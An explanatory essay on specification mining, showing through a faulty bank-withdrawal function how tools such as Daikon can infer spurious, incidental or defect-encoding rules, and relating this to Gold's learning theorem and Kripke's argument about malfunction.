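# Inferring Intended Behaviour from the Observed Behaviour of a Faulty System

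## What is a mined specification, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Specification mining automatically infers rules about what a program should do. A mining tool analyses the program's source code or records of its runs, and outputs a list of statements such as "the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount". Engineers use these lists to document old code, test it and look for bugs. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced the approach under this name.

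A program is good evidence of what its makers wanted only where they got it right. A defect, or bug, is a part of a program that makes its behaviour differ from what the people responsible for it want. Where a program contains a defect, a tool may infer rules that describe the defect as accurately as other rules describe the intended behaviour.

### Specifications, and why most programs lack them

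A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For a single function, programmers usually split it into a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. *Mining Function Specifications*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, gives the example of a square root function: the precondition is that x is not negative, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals x. A computer can use these conditions to check any square root function, even though they don't describe a method for finding the root. An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) lists simple examples, such as a variable being constant, never being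 zero, or always staying within some range.

Testing also needs a standard, because something has to decide whether a program's output for a given input is right. Software engineers call this the test oracle, and it is usually an assertion about the expected output. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a human has to judge the output.

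A written specification would supply the oracle, but few programs have one. Nimmer and Ernst, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, observe that few programmers write specifications, formal or informal, before they code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) reports that writing them afterwards is slow and error-prone, and requires a command of logical formulas that many engineers lack. Ammons and colleagues also give an economic reason. A rule like "never follow a null pointer" is worth the effort of stating because it applies to every program in a language, whereas a rule about one program's own data structures benefits only that program, and only a handful of people understand those structures well enough to state it. More than twenty years later, *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) still names the absence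 of specifications as a key bottleneck, because tools that could verify code go unused when there is nothing to verify it against.

A mined specification is a list of rules that a tool has extracted from finished code. Some authors reserve the word "specification" for a description of intended behaviour that somebody wrote in advance. Nimmer and Ernst use it more broadly, arguing that it is not useful to classify a formula by who wrote it, when, and in what mental state, and that the mental state is unknowable anyway. They invite readers who disagree to substitute "description of program behavior" throughout. For some uses the substitution makes no difference, but it matters as soon as someone treats the description as a standard that the program has to meet.

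### Where the evidence comes from

A specification can be mined from the values that variables take during test runs. The mining tool adds instructions to the program that record a trace of what it does in each run. *simple invariant miner* (2026), a tutorial, builds a simple tool of this kind in Python. The tool generates many candidate rules from templates, such as "x is at least 0" or "x equals y", checks them against every recorded state, and discards a candidate the first time it fails. It reports the remaining rules as "likely invariants" because a finite number of runs cannot prove that they always hold. Daikon is the best-known tool of this kind.

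A mined specification can also describe sequences of calls. An API is the set of operations that a software library offers to other programs, and many APIs work only if the operations are called in a particular order. Ammons and colleagues traced programs that use such APIs. Their running example is a server that communicates over a network through "sockets". It creates a socket, binds it to an address, listens, accepts a connection, reads and writes, and closes. Their tool uses such traces to build a state machine, a diagram of which call may follow which. The method assumes that common behaviour is correct.

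The remaining source is the program's text, which a tool can analyse without running the program. This analysis covers executions that no test triggers. Its drawback, according to Ammons and colleagues, is that the text mixes paths the program can take with paths it never can, and correct paths with buggy ones. In their server example, one return statement leaves the function without closing the socket. That path has the same status in the text as every other, but it appears in the traces only if a rare condition holds. Most recent tools that use large language models nevertheless work from source code, as Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*

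### One faulty function, three wrong rules

Suppose a bank wants a function withdraw(balance, amount) that allows any withdrawal up to and including the whole balance. A programmer writes this:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if not (0 < amount < balance):
        raise Refused()
    write_log(amount)
    balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

The second comparison should have been "less than or equal to". The programmer wrote "less than", so a customer with 300 in the account can take out 299 but not 300, and nobody can empty an account.

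Suppose also that the tests make three successful withdrawals: 20 from 120, 45 from 60, and 500 from 800. From the source text and the traces, a miner might report five rules about successful withdrawals. The amount is above zero. The new balance is the old balance minus the amount. The amount is at most 500. The log entry is written before the balance changes. The new balance is above zero.

The bank would happily sign the rules about the positive amount and the subtraction. The other three are wrong, each for its own reason.

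"The amount is at most 500" is a *spurious* rule because it held in the observed runs but is false of the program in general. The function sets no maximum, but the tester happened to pick small amounts. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef describe a real case from their own banking program in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference* (2017). A test deposited 100 into an account that held 35, and Daikon inferred that a deposit is always at least 35, which would rule out a deposit of 10.

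More test runs are the cure for this. A single withdrawal of 900 from 2,000 refutes the ceiling of 500, and a candidate that has failed once never comes back. But the runs have to be varied. When Chircop and colleagues went from 37 tests to 140, the number of correct rules doubled, from 448 to 898, and the number of incorrect ones rose faster, from 982 to 2,340. The larger test suite reached more of the program while still using a few fixed values for each behaviour, so each newly visited place was a fresh opportunity for coincidence. (One of the rules they got was that the amount is always 200, 100 or 50.)

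"The log entry is written before the balance changes" is an *incidental* rule. It is true of the program, but nobody intended it or needs it. The programmer had to put the two lines in some order and happened to choose this one. Every further run will confirm the rule, and so will a proof from the source text, but swapping the lines would do no harm. Whether the rule is incidental depends on what the bank needs, not on the code. A bank that wants a record of each withdrawal to survive a crash halfway through might insist on exactly this order, and then the same rule, mined from the same function, would be a requirement.

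"The balance after a withdrawal is above zero" is a *defect-encoding* rule, meaning it is true of the program only because of a defect, so a corrected program would break it. Running the faulty program more times cannot refute the rule. A withdrawal of 300 from an account that holds 300 should refute it, but the faulty function rejects the withdrawal, so there is no new balance to record. A tester who had written down the expected balance, zero, could use it as an oracle to expose the error, but that oracle depends on knowing what the bank wants, which no trace of this function contains.

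In Liu and colleagues' notation, a behaviour is a pair of states, one before a call and one after it. B_code is the set of all behaviours the program can exhibit, and B_test is the set that the tests have exercised. A miner that works from traces keeps a rule if every behaviour in B_test satisfies it. More tests enlarge B_test and may add a behaviour that breaks a spurious rule. But B_test is always a subset of B_code, so no test run can refute a rule that every behaviour in B_code satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it. Incidental rules and defect-encoding rules are both of this kind.

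A correct program may obey the log rule or break it, because the bank permits both. But no correct program can obey the rule about balances above zero, because the bank requires behaviour that breaks it.

A verifier checks a rule against all possible executions of the code instead of a sample. This eliminates the ceiling of 500, but when the code is faulty, a verifier can still accept a wrong rule and reject the right one. It will prove that balances stay above zero, because the function only proceeds when the amount is less than the balance, so the difference is positive. The bank actually wants the function to return the difference for every amount from 1 up to and including the balance. The verifier will reject that rule, with a withdrawal of 300 from a balance of 300 as the counterexample.

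Some tools build this into a loop. Liu and colleagues describe one that gets a candidate specification from a language model, checks it against the code, and returns any counterexample to the model for revision. They explicitly treat the implementation as the reference, because they have in mind industrial software that has run for years and that its owners trust. That may be reasonable for such software, but applied to withdraw, the loop would lead the model to revise a correct specification towards the buggy behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* that a faithful specification should fail verification when the code is wrong, and that a pass is "not always a success signal".

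### Correct by which standard?

Researchers score miners on precision, the share of reported rules that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct rules that the miner reports. In an example from Nimmer and Ernst, a miner reports six rules, four of which are correct, and misses only one correct rule. Its precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and its recall is 4/5, or 0.80.

Both numbers depend on which rules count as correct, and Nimmer and Ernst stress that correctness is always relative to some standard. The five rules for withdraw show how much the choice of standard matters.

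| Mined rule | True of the code? | Wanted by the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is above zero | yes | yes |
| The new balance is the old balance minus the amount | yes | yes |
| The amount is at most 500 | no | no |
| The log entry is written before the balance changes | yes | no |
| The balance after a withdrawal is above zero | yes | no |

Precision is 4/5, or 0.80, measured against the code, but 2/5, or 0.40, measured against the intention. Recall also depends on which one is used. The bank also wants a withdrawal of the full balance to succeed, and the miner cannot find that rule. Missing it lowers recall if the list of correct rules is based on what the bank wants, but not if the list is based on the code, because the rule would not be on that list.

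Some published scores measure mined rules against the code, and others measure them against the programmer's intention. Nimmer and Ernst measured against the code. They ran Daikon on eleven Java programs, passed its output to a static checker, and counted how many of the rules the checker could prove and how many it needed but did not get. Precision was 0.96 and recall 0.91. They note that no checker can assess how well the rules reflect what the programmer intended. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a tool based on language models, also measures against the code, counting a rule as correct if a verifier accepts it inside the source code. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) describes the usual procedure for scoring rules about call order, which take the form of a state machine. Experimenters generate random call sequences from the mined model and calculate precision as the share that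 a "ground-truth" model accepts. For recall, they generate sequences from the ground-truth model and calculate the share that the mined model accepts. Whether these scores measure agreement with the code or with the intention depends on where the ground-truth model came from.

Measuring against the intention takes more work, because a person has to write the intention down first. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. Chircop and colleagues specified by hand how each method in their 1,549-line banking program should behave. With all 140 tests, Daikon recovered 97.93% of the properties in that specification, but only 27.73% of what it reported was correct.

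The change of standard may not explain the whole gap between 0.96 and 0.28. The programs also differ, and Nimmer and Ernst extended weak test suites until the results improved, which removes spurious rules. Chircop and colleagues trace many of the bad rules behind the low figure to tests that reused the same few values. Defects don't explain that figure, because Chircop and colleagues wanted a system without faults so that Daikon would observe correct behaviour.

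## Can observed behaviour alone settle what was intended?

A miner has to work out what a program should do from a record of what it did. Ammons and colleagues formally stated this task in four versions. The first three cannot be solved, so in the fourth they changed what counts as success, which gave them a problem they could at least attempt.

### Four statements of the problem

Let I be the set of all traces of interactions with an API, and let C be the subset of correct traces. The miner gets a training set T of traces from I, without labels showing which are in C. Problem 2.1 is to find an automaton, or state machine, that generates exactly the traces in C.

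This puts no limit on what C may be. For some sets, no program can list all the members, and then the automaton doesn't exist. Ammons and colleagues therefore required C to be *regular*, which means that an automaton with finitely many states can generate it. They chose this restriction because the checking tools they had in mind accept only finite-state specifications, and because decent algorithms for learning such automata already existed.

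Whole traces rarely fit the restriction. A program that allocates n blocks of memory and then frees them all makes equal numbers of the two calls, which a finite-state machine can't check when n has no limit. But the part of the trace that involves a single block contains only one call to allocate it and one to free it, and this pattern is the same for every block. Ammons and colleagues call such a fragment an interaction scenario and limit the number of objects it may involve.

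Problem 2.2 is the original task with these restrictions. C_S is now the regular set of correct scenarios, T_S is an unlabelled training set of scenarios, and the miner has to find a finite-state automaton for exactly C_S. The task is still impossible, because nothing in the problem statement connects T_S with C_S. Ammons and colleagues left the connection open on purpose, to allow for training data with bugs in it. As a result, any set of scenarios is a valid training set whatever C_S is, so the miner can learn nothing about C_S from T_S.

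Problem 2.3 supplies a connection by assuming that the data contain no errors. The miner receives an infinite sequence of scenarios, all from C_S, in which every correct scenario appears at least once. After each scenario, it outputs an automaton. It succeeds if its output eventually stops changing and generates exactly C_S. This test is generous because the miner may be wrong for any finite number of steps and needn't detect when it has become right. Yet no single miner can pass it for every regular C_S, which follows from a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 about learning languages from examples.

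The proof pits the miner against an adversary who chooses the order of the examples. Suppose a correct scenario for a file API is to open a file, read it any number of times, and close it. Call the scenario with no reads r0, the one with a single read r1, and so on. The adversary first shows r0 over and over. Repeated forever, that would be a complete presentation of the set {r0}, which is regular, so a successful miner must at some point output an automaton for {r0}. When it does, the adversary alternates r0 and r1 until the miner outputs an automaton for {r0, r1}. The adversary then adds r2, and so on without end. The whole sequence contains every scenario in the infinite set and nothing else, so it is a fair presentation of that set, but the miner has changed its answer infinitely often. Ammons and colleagues explain that this happens because any finite sequence of examples from an infinite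 language could also have come from a finite one, and the miner has no basis for preferring either.

The miner can overcome this with extra knowledge, such as a guarantee that the right automaton has at most ten states. Only finitely many such automata exist over a fixed list of operations, so the miner can always choose one that generates everything seen so far and contains no narrower candidate that also does. The examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks some correct scenario, and C_S is then the narrowest one left. Cognitive scientists have used the theorem in a dispute about how children learn language. As Johnson (2004) sets out the argument, a child who never learns which sentences are wrong needs some other mechanism to keep her from settling on too permissive a language.

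Labels would also work if the miner were given every possible scenario, each marked correct or incorrect. It could go through all finite-state automata in order and keep the first that agrees with the labels so far. Some label would eventually contradict each wrong automaton. But whoever writes the labels has to know what was intended.

Problem 2.4 gives up on generating exactly the correct scenarios. It assumes a target automaton M in which every transition has a probability, so that M produces some scenarios often and others rarely. Call the resulting distribution P_M. Given a tolerance ε and a risk δ, the miner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton M′ such that

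D(P_M, P_M′) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. It must also do this in reasonable time, which here means time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of operations. Even that is too much to ask in general. Earlier results had ruled out an efficient solution for reasonable choices of D, and the efficient method that did exist couldn't handle loops, which real protocols are full of. Ammons and colleagues settled for a greedy learner that comes with no guarantee.

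The success condition no longer includes C_S. A miner succeeds by matching P_M, whichever traces P_M makes probable. Intention enters only through one sentence in the set-up, which states that P_M "intuitively" gives high probabilities to correct traces and low ones to incorrect traces. This provides the connection between data and correctness that Problem 2.2 lacked, but it assumes that programmers mostly get things right. The miner can't check that assumption against the traces without already knowing which traces are correct.

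### Nine calls and 512 policies

Problem 2.3 isolates the difficulty of generalising from finitely many runs, because it grants that every run is right. The withdraw function can isolate the difficulty of telling right runs from wrong ones, provided the bank is small enough to test completely. Suppose that balances and amounts can only be 1, 2 or 3. Then only nine calls are possible, and the faulty function, which demands that the amount be less than the balance, gives these results:

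| Balance before | Withdraw 1 | Withdraw 2 | Withdraw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | refused | refused |
| 2 | 1 left | refused | refused |
| 3 | 2 left | 1 left | refused |

This table leaves nothing to generalise. A miner given only the first column might have inferred that customers always withdraw 1, but the withdrawal of 2 from 3 would have corrected that.

Suppose two banks run this code and get the same table of results. One lets customers withdraw everything they have, so it regards three of the refusals as wrong (1 from 1, 2 from 2, 3 from 3). The other requires at least 1 to stay in every account, so it accepts all nine results.

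The table excludes no policy. There are 2⁹, or 512, policies that specify only whether to pay or refuse each of the nine calls. Exactly one agrees with the whole table, but it is sure to be the intended policy only if the program has no defects, which is in doubt.

We might reasonably assume that the program is nearly right, but which policy this favours depends on how we measure closeness. If we count differences from the table, the right policy, which lets customers withdraw their whole balance, differs in three places. Forty-six policies differ in fewer, including one that lets a customer with 1 in the account withdraw 3. In the source text, however, changing a single comparison would produce the right policy. The choice of measure depends on what mistakes programmers actually make, which the table doesn't show.

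Frequencies don't rescue the inference either. Every attempt to withdraw 3 from 3 ends in a refusal, so the outcome that the first bank wants has probability zero. A perfect solution to Problem 2.4 would reproduce the refusals faithfully. (Pooling the traces of many programs that use the same API is a different matter, since they need not all share the bug.)

### Kripke's broken machines

Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in an argument about minds, first in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and again in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the argument from a transcript of the lecture. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, one version of which holds that mental states relate to the brain as the states of a program relate to the computer that runs it. This assumes there is a fact about which program a physical object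 is running, and Kripke doubted that anything in the object could determine it.

The book is better known for a puzzle about addition. In Verheggen's version, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic asks someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 how she knows that by "+" she meant plus and not *quus*, a function that gives the sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both. So far, this is a problem of generalising from finitely many cases, and a complete list of her answers would seem to solve it.

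Any physical calculator will sometimes give a wrong answer, and one day it will stop answering. So the function it is meant to compute can't simply be the one that matches its outputs, even if somebody could write down every output it will ever give. We have to decide which outputs to discount as errors. Burgess traces the problem to the phrase "x is malfunctioning", which seems to describe a property that x has by itself but expresses a relation: x is malfunctioning *if considered as an implementation of program y*. Once somebody has specified y, whether x is malfunctioning is arguably an ordinary physical question, but nothing in x specifies y. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, concludes that, relative to an eccentric program, a machine with a melted component could be working perfectly, and a component that doesn't melt could be the fault.

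The argument also applies to withdraw, although Kripke's machines fail to carry out their program, whereas the computer runs withdraw correctly and the program itself falls short of what the bank wants. Alan Turing had already distinguished the two cases in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts. In errors of functioning, the machine departs from its program, while in errors of conclusion, a machine that works correctly still fails at its task. In both cases, whether there is a fault depends on what the behaviour is compared with. Withdraw is faulty as an implementation of "customers may take everything" and correct as an implementation of "at least 1 must stay", and a tester could confirm both by running the code.

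### Opening the machine, and asking for normal conditions

Opening the machine may not settle what it computes, because logic gates can also be interpreted in more than one way. A gate that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if high voltage stands for 0. One former programmer, commenting on Feser's article, conceded that inputs and outputs are ambiguous but insisted that logic gates are not. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of how physical systems compute functions, and maintains that it can meet Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

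We can accept the retort entirely for withdraw. The source text has no clause about 57 or any other magic number, so reading it rules out every rival in the style of quus. It shows what the function will do with every possible balance, as the nine-entry table did for the small bank. But it doesn't show whether the "less than" sign at the crucial spot belongs there, which is what the reader wanted to know.

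Another reply is that a machine is meant to compute the function it would compute under ideal conditions, if nothing went wrong. Kripke answers that "went wrong" already presupposes a choice of program, which Burgess calls the single most crucial point in the discussion.

In software, the appeal to normal conditions does have a use. If one cash machine in a thousand pays out odd sums, engineers can compare it with the rest and find the faulty chip without knowing the bank's policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a relevant distinction by Floridi, Fresco and Primiero. A single artefact *dysfunctions* when it doesn't behave as others of its type do, while poor design can affect the whole type. Every copy of withdraw refuses 300 from an account of 300, even on flawless hardware, and better conditions would only make it do so more consistently. To idealise the defect away, one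 would have to ask what the function would have done if the programmer had made no mistake, and the answer depends on the bank's policy.

### Function and simplicity

Perhaps the question is what withdraw is *for*. Causal-role theories tie an object's function to its actual physical capacities. A 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Peter Kroes on the problem this creates. If an artefact lacks the capacity to perform its intended function, then by definition it doesn't have that function, so it can't malfunction. On this theory, withdraw has no bug, because the code can't pay out a full balance and so paying out full balances was never its function.

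History looks more promising. One might say that hearts are for pumping because pumping kept our ancestors alive, so a diseased heart keeps that function even when it can't perform it. Similarly, the bank has kept withdraw in service because it pays customers their money. Feser relays an objection from Jeff Buechner, another expositor of Kripke's lecture, that for any program natural selection might have given us, some alternative would have had equal survival value. The alternatives tend to sound contrived for brains, but the one for withdraw is ordinary, because in all its years of service the function has only ever paid out less than the full balance.

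Kripke also considered the view that a calculator counts as multiplying because multiplication is the simplest function that its answers approximate. He objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis answer that some distinctions are natural regardless of what humans think. Burgess admits that he finds this answer unbelievable but has no argument against it.

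Whatever its standing in metaphysics, a preference for simple rules earns its keep in mining. A short list of templates is such a preference, and it keeps out countless gerrymandered rules that fit the same traces. But it can't decide between the two banks, because "amount < balance" is no simpler than "amount <= balance". It may even do harm. Suppose one weighs the whole explanation, the policy together with the mistakes that turned it into this code. "They meant what they wrote" then needs no mistakes at all, and it will tend to beat the truth whenever there is a bug. (A theorem about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour turns on a similar trade-off.)

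### Does a buggy program miscompute?

Philosophers of computing debate whether a computation can go wrong at all, a question that descends from Kripke's. Gualtiero Piccinini says it can. He thinks of a computer as a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. On his account, a system miscomputes when it fails to follow the procedure it's supposed to. He lists five varieties of miscomputation, including errors relative to the designer's intentions, errors relative to the blueprint, and incorrect programming.

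Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects all five. He imagines a component built as an AND gate whose sensitivity to voltage drifts until it computes OR. He agrees that the component has malfunctioned. But he argues that because it understands nothing, "following a rule" can only mean responding to voltages as its present structure dictates, which it still does. Programming errors are easier for him to explain, because the machine executes the bad instructions correctly and they are bad only relative to what the programmer wanted.

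On this account, `withdraw` computes correctly, and the blame lies with whoever wrote it. *Can't Software Malfunction* examines the related claim that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error, and finds that it presupposes two things: that the engineer completely controls the machine's behaviour, and that software is self-contained. These assumptions seem harmless when the error is one wrong comparison sign in a short function, but a large banking system built from other people's libraries may well violate both.

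The word "miscomputation" may not matter much. Dewhurst discusses a proposal by Tucker, who keeps the word and distinguishes a system's *actual* function, which depends only on its physical structure, from its *proper* function, which depends on wider facts such as the designer's intentions or a history of selection. A miscomputation is then a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputations, but would apply the term "computation" only to the actual function. On either view, a specification miner can recover the actual function of withdraw from its traces and code, but not its proper function, which depends on facts about the bank.

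### What the designer adds

Kripke's difficulty arises for an object that "just fell from the sky". He didn't find ordinary computers mysterious, because people build them with definite intentions about which algorithms they should run. The remaining reply is therefore to appeal to the designer.

Turner builds an account of specifications on this in *Computational Intention*. His example is a logical formula that defines the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The formula is only mathematics until somebody gives it authority over a program, which makes it a specification. Turner (2013) remarks in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* that, by the same reasoning, a physical object that accidentally does arithmetic isn't thereby a calculator. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* makes the stronger claim that having an intended function is part of what it is to be an artefact, so malfunctions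 belong to reality and not just to our concepts. Accepting this claim doesn't by itself give us a way to identify a malfunction in a trace.

In practice, Turner's account determines what to correct when a statement about a program disagrees with the program, which is the statement if it is a description and the program if it is a specification. A mined rule is at first a description. "The balance after a withdrawal is above zero" accurately describes the faulty withdraw, but it becomes a specification once somebody uses it to reject the repaired version.

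Of all the replies, only the appeal to the designer gives the right answer about withdraw, which is that the refusals are wrong because the bank wanted customers to be able to take everything. The standard has to be what the people responsible for the system want, not what the programmer meant, since the programmer may have misread the policy and typed "less than" deliberately. The wishes of those responsible may also be less definite than the example has assumed. Perhaps all that anybody at the bank ever said or thought was "up to the balance", and nobody considered a withdrawal of 300 from a balance of 300. Kripke's sceptic could then question what the bank itself intended, since its past words and thoughts need not settle whether that withdrawal should be allowed.

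According to the 2019 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Turner draws on David Pears's commentary on Wittgenstein to locate intention in how people use a definition. People intend a definition as a specification when they treat it as the standard and justify their verdicts by it. Suppose the bank learns that `withdraw` refused to take 300 from an account of 300. The bank may order a repair, reply that accounts must never fall to zero, or decide only then which behaviour it wants. Each of these responses is also observed behaviour, but it is the bank's, so no trace of `withdraw` contains it.

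## What does an invariant detector learn from a program with a bug?

Ernst (2000) argues in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* that most programmers have invariants in mind when they write code, consciously or not. He built Daikon to recover them. If the program has a bug, some of the invariants Daikon reports may be ones nobody had in mind. How many depends on how Daikon selects invariants and on whether the bug shows in all, some or none of the relevant runs.

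### From test runs to a list of rules

Daikon instruments a program by adding recording instructions, mainly where procedures start and return. Each visit to one of these points produces a *sample*, a row with the values of all the variables in scope. The row for a return also includes the values from the start of the same call, so that Daikon can relate the state before to the state after. Daikon then adds derived variables, such as the length of an array or the sum of its elements, because an important rule may concern a quantity that the programmer never stored.

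The bank's three successful withdrawals give three samples at the point where `withdraw` returns.

| Balance before | Amount | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 800 | 500 | 300 |

Daikon takes its candidate rules from a fixed list of templates. Templates for one variable include that x is constant, lies between two limits, is never zero, or always leaves the same remainder when divided by some number. Those for two variables include that x is at most y, or that y = ax + b. Those for three include that z = ax + by + c, or that z is the larger of x and y. Other templates cover properties of lists, such as being sorted. Daikon tries each template on every variable, pair or triple that it fits. Ernst chose templates that seemed natural and widely useful, and left out others, such as linear rules over four variables, to limit computation. Daikon will never report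 a rule outside the list, however consistently the rule holds.

The constants a, b and c come from the data. After the first two withdrawals, a line fits the amounts and new balances exactly, with the new balance equal to 168 minus 3.4 times the amount. This line predicts a balance of −1,532 after the third withdrawal, so Daikon discards it. For the template with three variables, three samples fix the constants at 1, −1 and 0, which gives the rule that the new balance is the old balance minus the amount. But almost any three samples will fit some rule of this form exactly, so the fourth withdrawal is the first real test of the subtraction rule.

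Discarding candidates at their first counterexample keeps the amount of computation low, because most wrong ones fail early. In *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues ran Daikon on a 136-line program that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Daikon started with about 5.5 million candidates, and the test runs refuted 99.6% of them. Of the 23,687 that remained, 9,985 followed logically from other rules and 10,694 failed a statistical test. Daikon reported the other 3,008, about 22 per line of code.

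### When a pattern is more than chance

Daikon uses a statistical test because a rule may remain only because there was too little data to refute it. For each remaining candidate, it computes the probability that the pattern would appear in random values and reports the rule only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets.

Every template has its own calculation. For the rule that x is never zero, Ernst assumes that x is equally likely to take any of r values, one of which is zero. A single sample then misses zero with probability 1 − 1/r, and s samples all miss it with probability

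(1 − 1/r)^s

Suppose that a correct `withdraw` could leave any balance from 0 to 99, and that the tests would produce these balances about equally often. Then r is 100, and the probability that the balance never reaches zero by chance falls as follows:

| Successful withdrawals (s) | Probability of never leaving zero by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

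If the limit is 0.01, Daikon will not report the rule until the 459th withdrawal. A correct program would probably produce a counterexample before then, because about one withdrawal in a hundred would empty the account and so break the rule. The faulty `withdraw` can't produce that counterexample, so each further test raises the confidence Daikon calculates for a rule that exists only because of the bug.

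The calculation is simplified, because Ernst gives the formula for a variable whose observed values lie on both sides of zero, and a balance after a withdrawal is never negative. Daikon would more likely catch this pattern with its test for limits. The test reports a lower limit if the values just above it appear about as often as expected, which suggests that the values stop there rather than gradually becoming rarer. After 500 withdrawals, the balances 1, 2 and 3 would each have appeared about five times, and zero would never have appeared. Daikon would report that the balance is at least 1, and omit "never zero" because it follows from that.

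The null hypothesis is that zero is missing by chance, and rejecting it is correct, because a wrong comparison sign keeps the balance from reaching zero. The calculation would be exactly the same if the cause were a bank policy. Ernst warns that the confidence level doesn't show whether a rule is true of all possible runs. It is used to decide which rules are worth showing to the user.

The tester's habits can also produce a pattern that isn't due to chance. Ernst ran Daikon on a textbook program that sums the elements of an array, using 100 random arrays with lengths spread evenly from 7 to 13. Daikon recovered the textbook's specification and found a condition that its author had forgotten to state, but it also reported that the length is always between 7 and 13. When Ernst drew the lengths and elements from a distribution that tails off gradually, with the same averages, such artefacts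 disappeared and the output was almost exactly the specification.

The samples also have to be independent evidence. The array program visits the start of its loop about eleven times per run without changing the array, and an early version of Daikon counted each visit as new evidence. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues show the resulting rules, including one that the array's length never equals its last element. They had set the limit at 0.01 partly to demonstrate such rules, and recommend a much smaller value in practice, since a tool that checks millions of candidates at 0.01 may report thousands of coincidences. Daikon later counted a sample only if the program had assigned the variable since the last visit. That change doesn't help with `withdraw`, which assigns a new balance in every successful call. A stricter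 limit only delays the bad rule. At one in a million, Daikon would report it after 1,375 withdrawals.

### Bugs that show in some runs, or in none

The bug in `withdraw` affects every attempt to empty an account, so the runs contain no exception to the rule it creates. Bugs that show only some of the time have a different effect. Suppose that the function instead deducted withdrawals of exactly 50 twice. One such withdrawal would refute the rule that the new balance is the old balance minus the amount, even if ten thousand others obeyed it, because Daikon has no template for "usually". The output would then contain no false statement about subtraction. It would simply lack the rule that matters most. (Daikon can also divide the samples by some condition and look for rules in each part. If it happened to separate withdrawals of 50 from the rest, the correct rule would reappear for the rest,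 and the bug would appear beside it as a special case.)

People notice a missing rule only if they expect it. Nimmer and Ernst found an example in a textbook implementation of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The operation that removes a single item also clears its slot, but the operation that empties the whole stack didn't clear the slots. Nimmer and Ernst expected Daikon to report that unused slots are always empty, and they found the error when they saw that it hadn't.

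Two software engineering professors used Daikon's output to extend a program that searches and replaces text. They believed that a certain loop always ran at least once, which required one index to be less than another. Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal to the other. They searched the recorded runs for cases where the two were equal and found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of a 100-element array, an error that had apparently gone unnoticed despite the 5,542 tests supplied with the program. Ernst then recomputed the invariants without the runs that triggered the error, which was sensible only because people had already recognised those runs as wrong.

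Ernst also compared 424 student programs written for one exercise, dividing pizzas fairly among a group. He chose eight relevant rules that Daikon found in programs with perfect grades and counted how many each program exhibited. The six programs with the lowest grade averaged 2.3, and the 98 with perfect grades averaged 4.3, so programs with bugs do tend to exhibit fewer of the rules. The count is a poor test for any single program, though, because 16 of the perfect ones exhibited only two. Some programs computed important values inside the instruction that printed them and never stored them in a variable, so Daikon could not record them.

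If a bug affects none of the observed runs, the traces are identical to those of the corrected program, so the detector mines the same rules. Those rules may well describe the intended behaviour. If they do, Nimmer and Ernst point out that a static checker will fail to verify them, which exposes the bug.

Even a spurious rule can help find a bug. Nimmer and Ernst tested Java's standard `Vector` class with a test suite that executed all of its code, and Daikon reported that a vector never contained empty (null) elements when the program converted it to text. The class permits such elements, but the tests never converted a vector that contained one. When the researchers investigated, they found that the conversion crashed on null elements, a bug that a later version of Java fixed.

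If no test of `withdraw` tries to take out a full balance, the correct and faulty versions produce the same samples, and the tool infers from both that balances stay above zero. This rule is spurious in the correct version and encodes the defect in the faulty one, but the samples can't show which kind of wrong rule the tool has found.

### How accurate are the rules?

Nimmer and Ernst measured their precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.91 on eleven programs with 2,449 lines of Java. They used ESC/Java, a static checker that looks for errors such as using an index outside an array, and edited Daikon's rules until ESC/Java could prove both the rules and the absence of such errors. Of the rules Daikon reported, ESC/Java verified 530 and failed to verify 24. Daikon had missed another 55 that the proofs needed.

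Most of the 24 rejected rules were true, but ESC/Java wasn't powerful enough to prove them. Daikon couldn't have found most of the missing rules, and 48 of the 55 came from two programs. One was a queue whose contents wrap around the end of an array, so the rule about which slots are empty needed a more complicated condition than any of Daikon's templates allowed.

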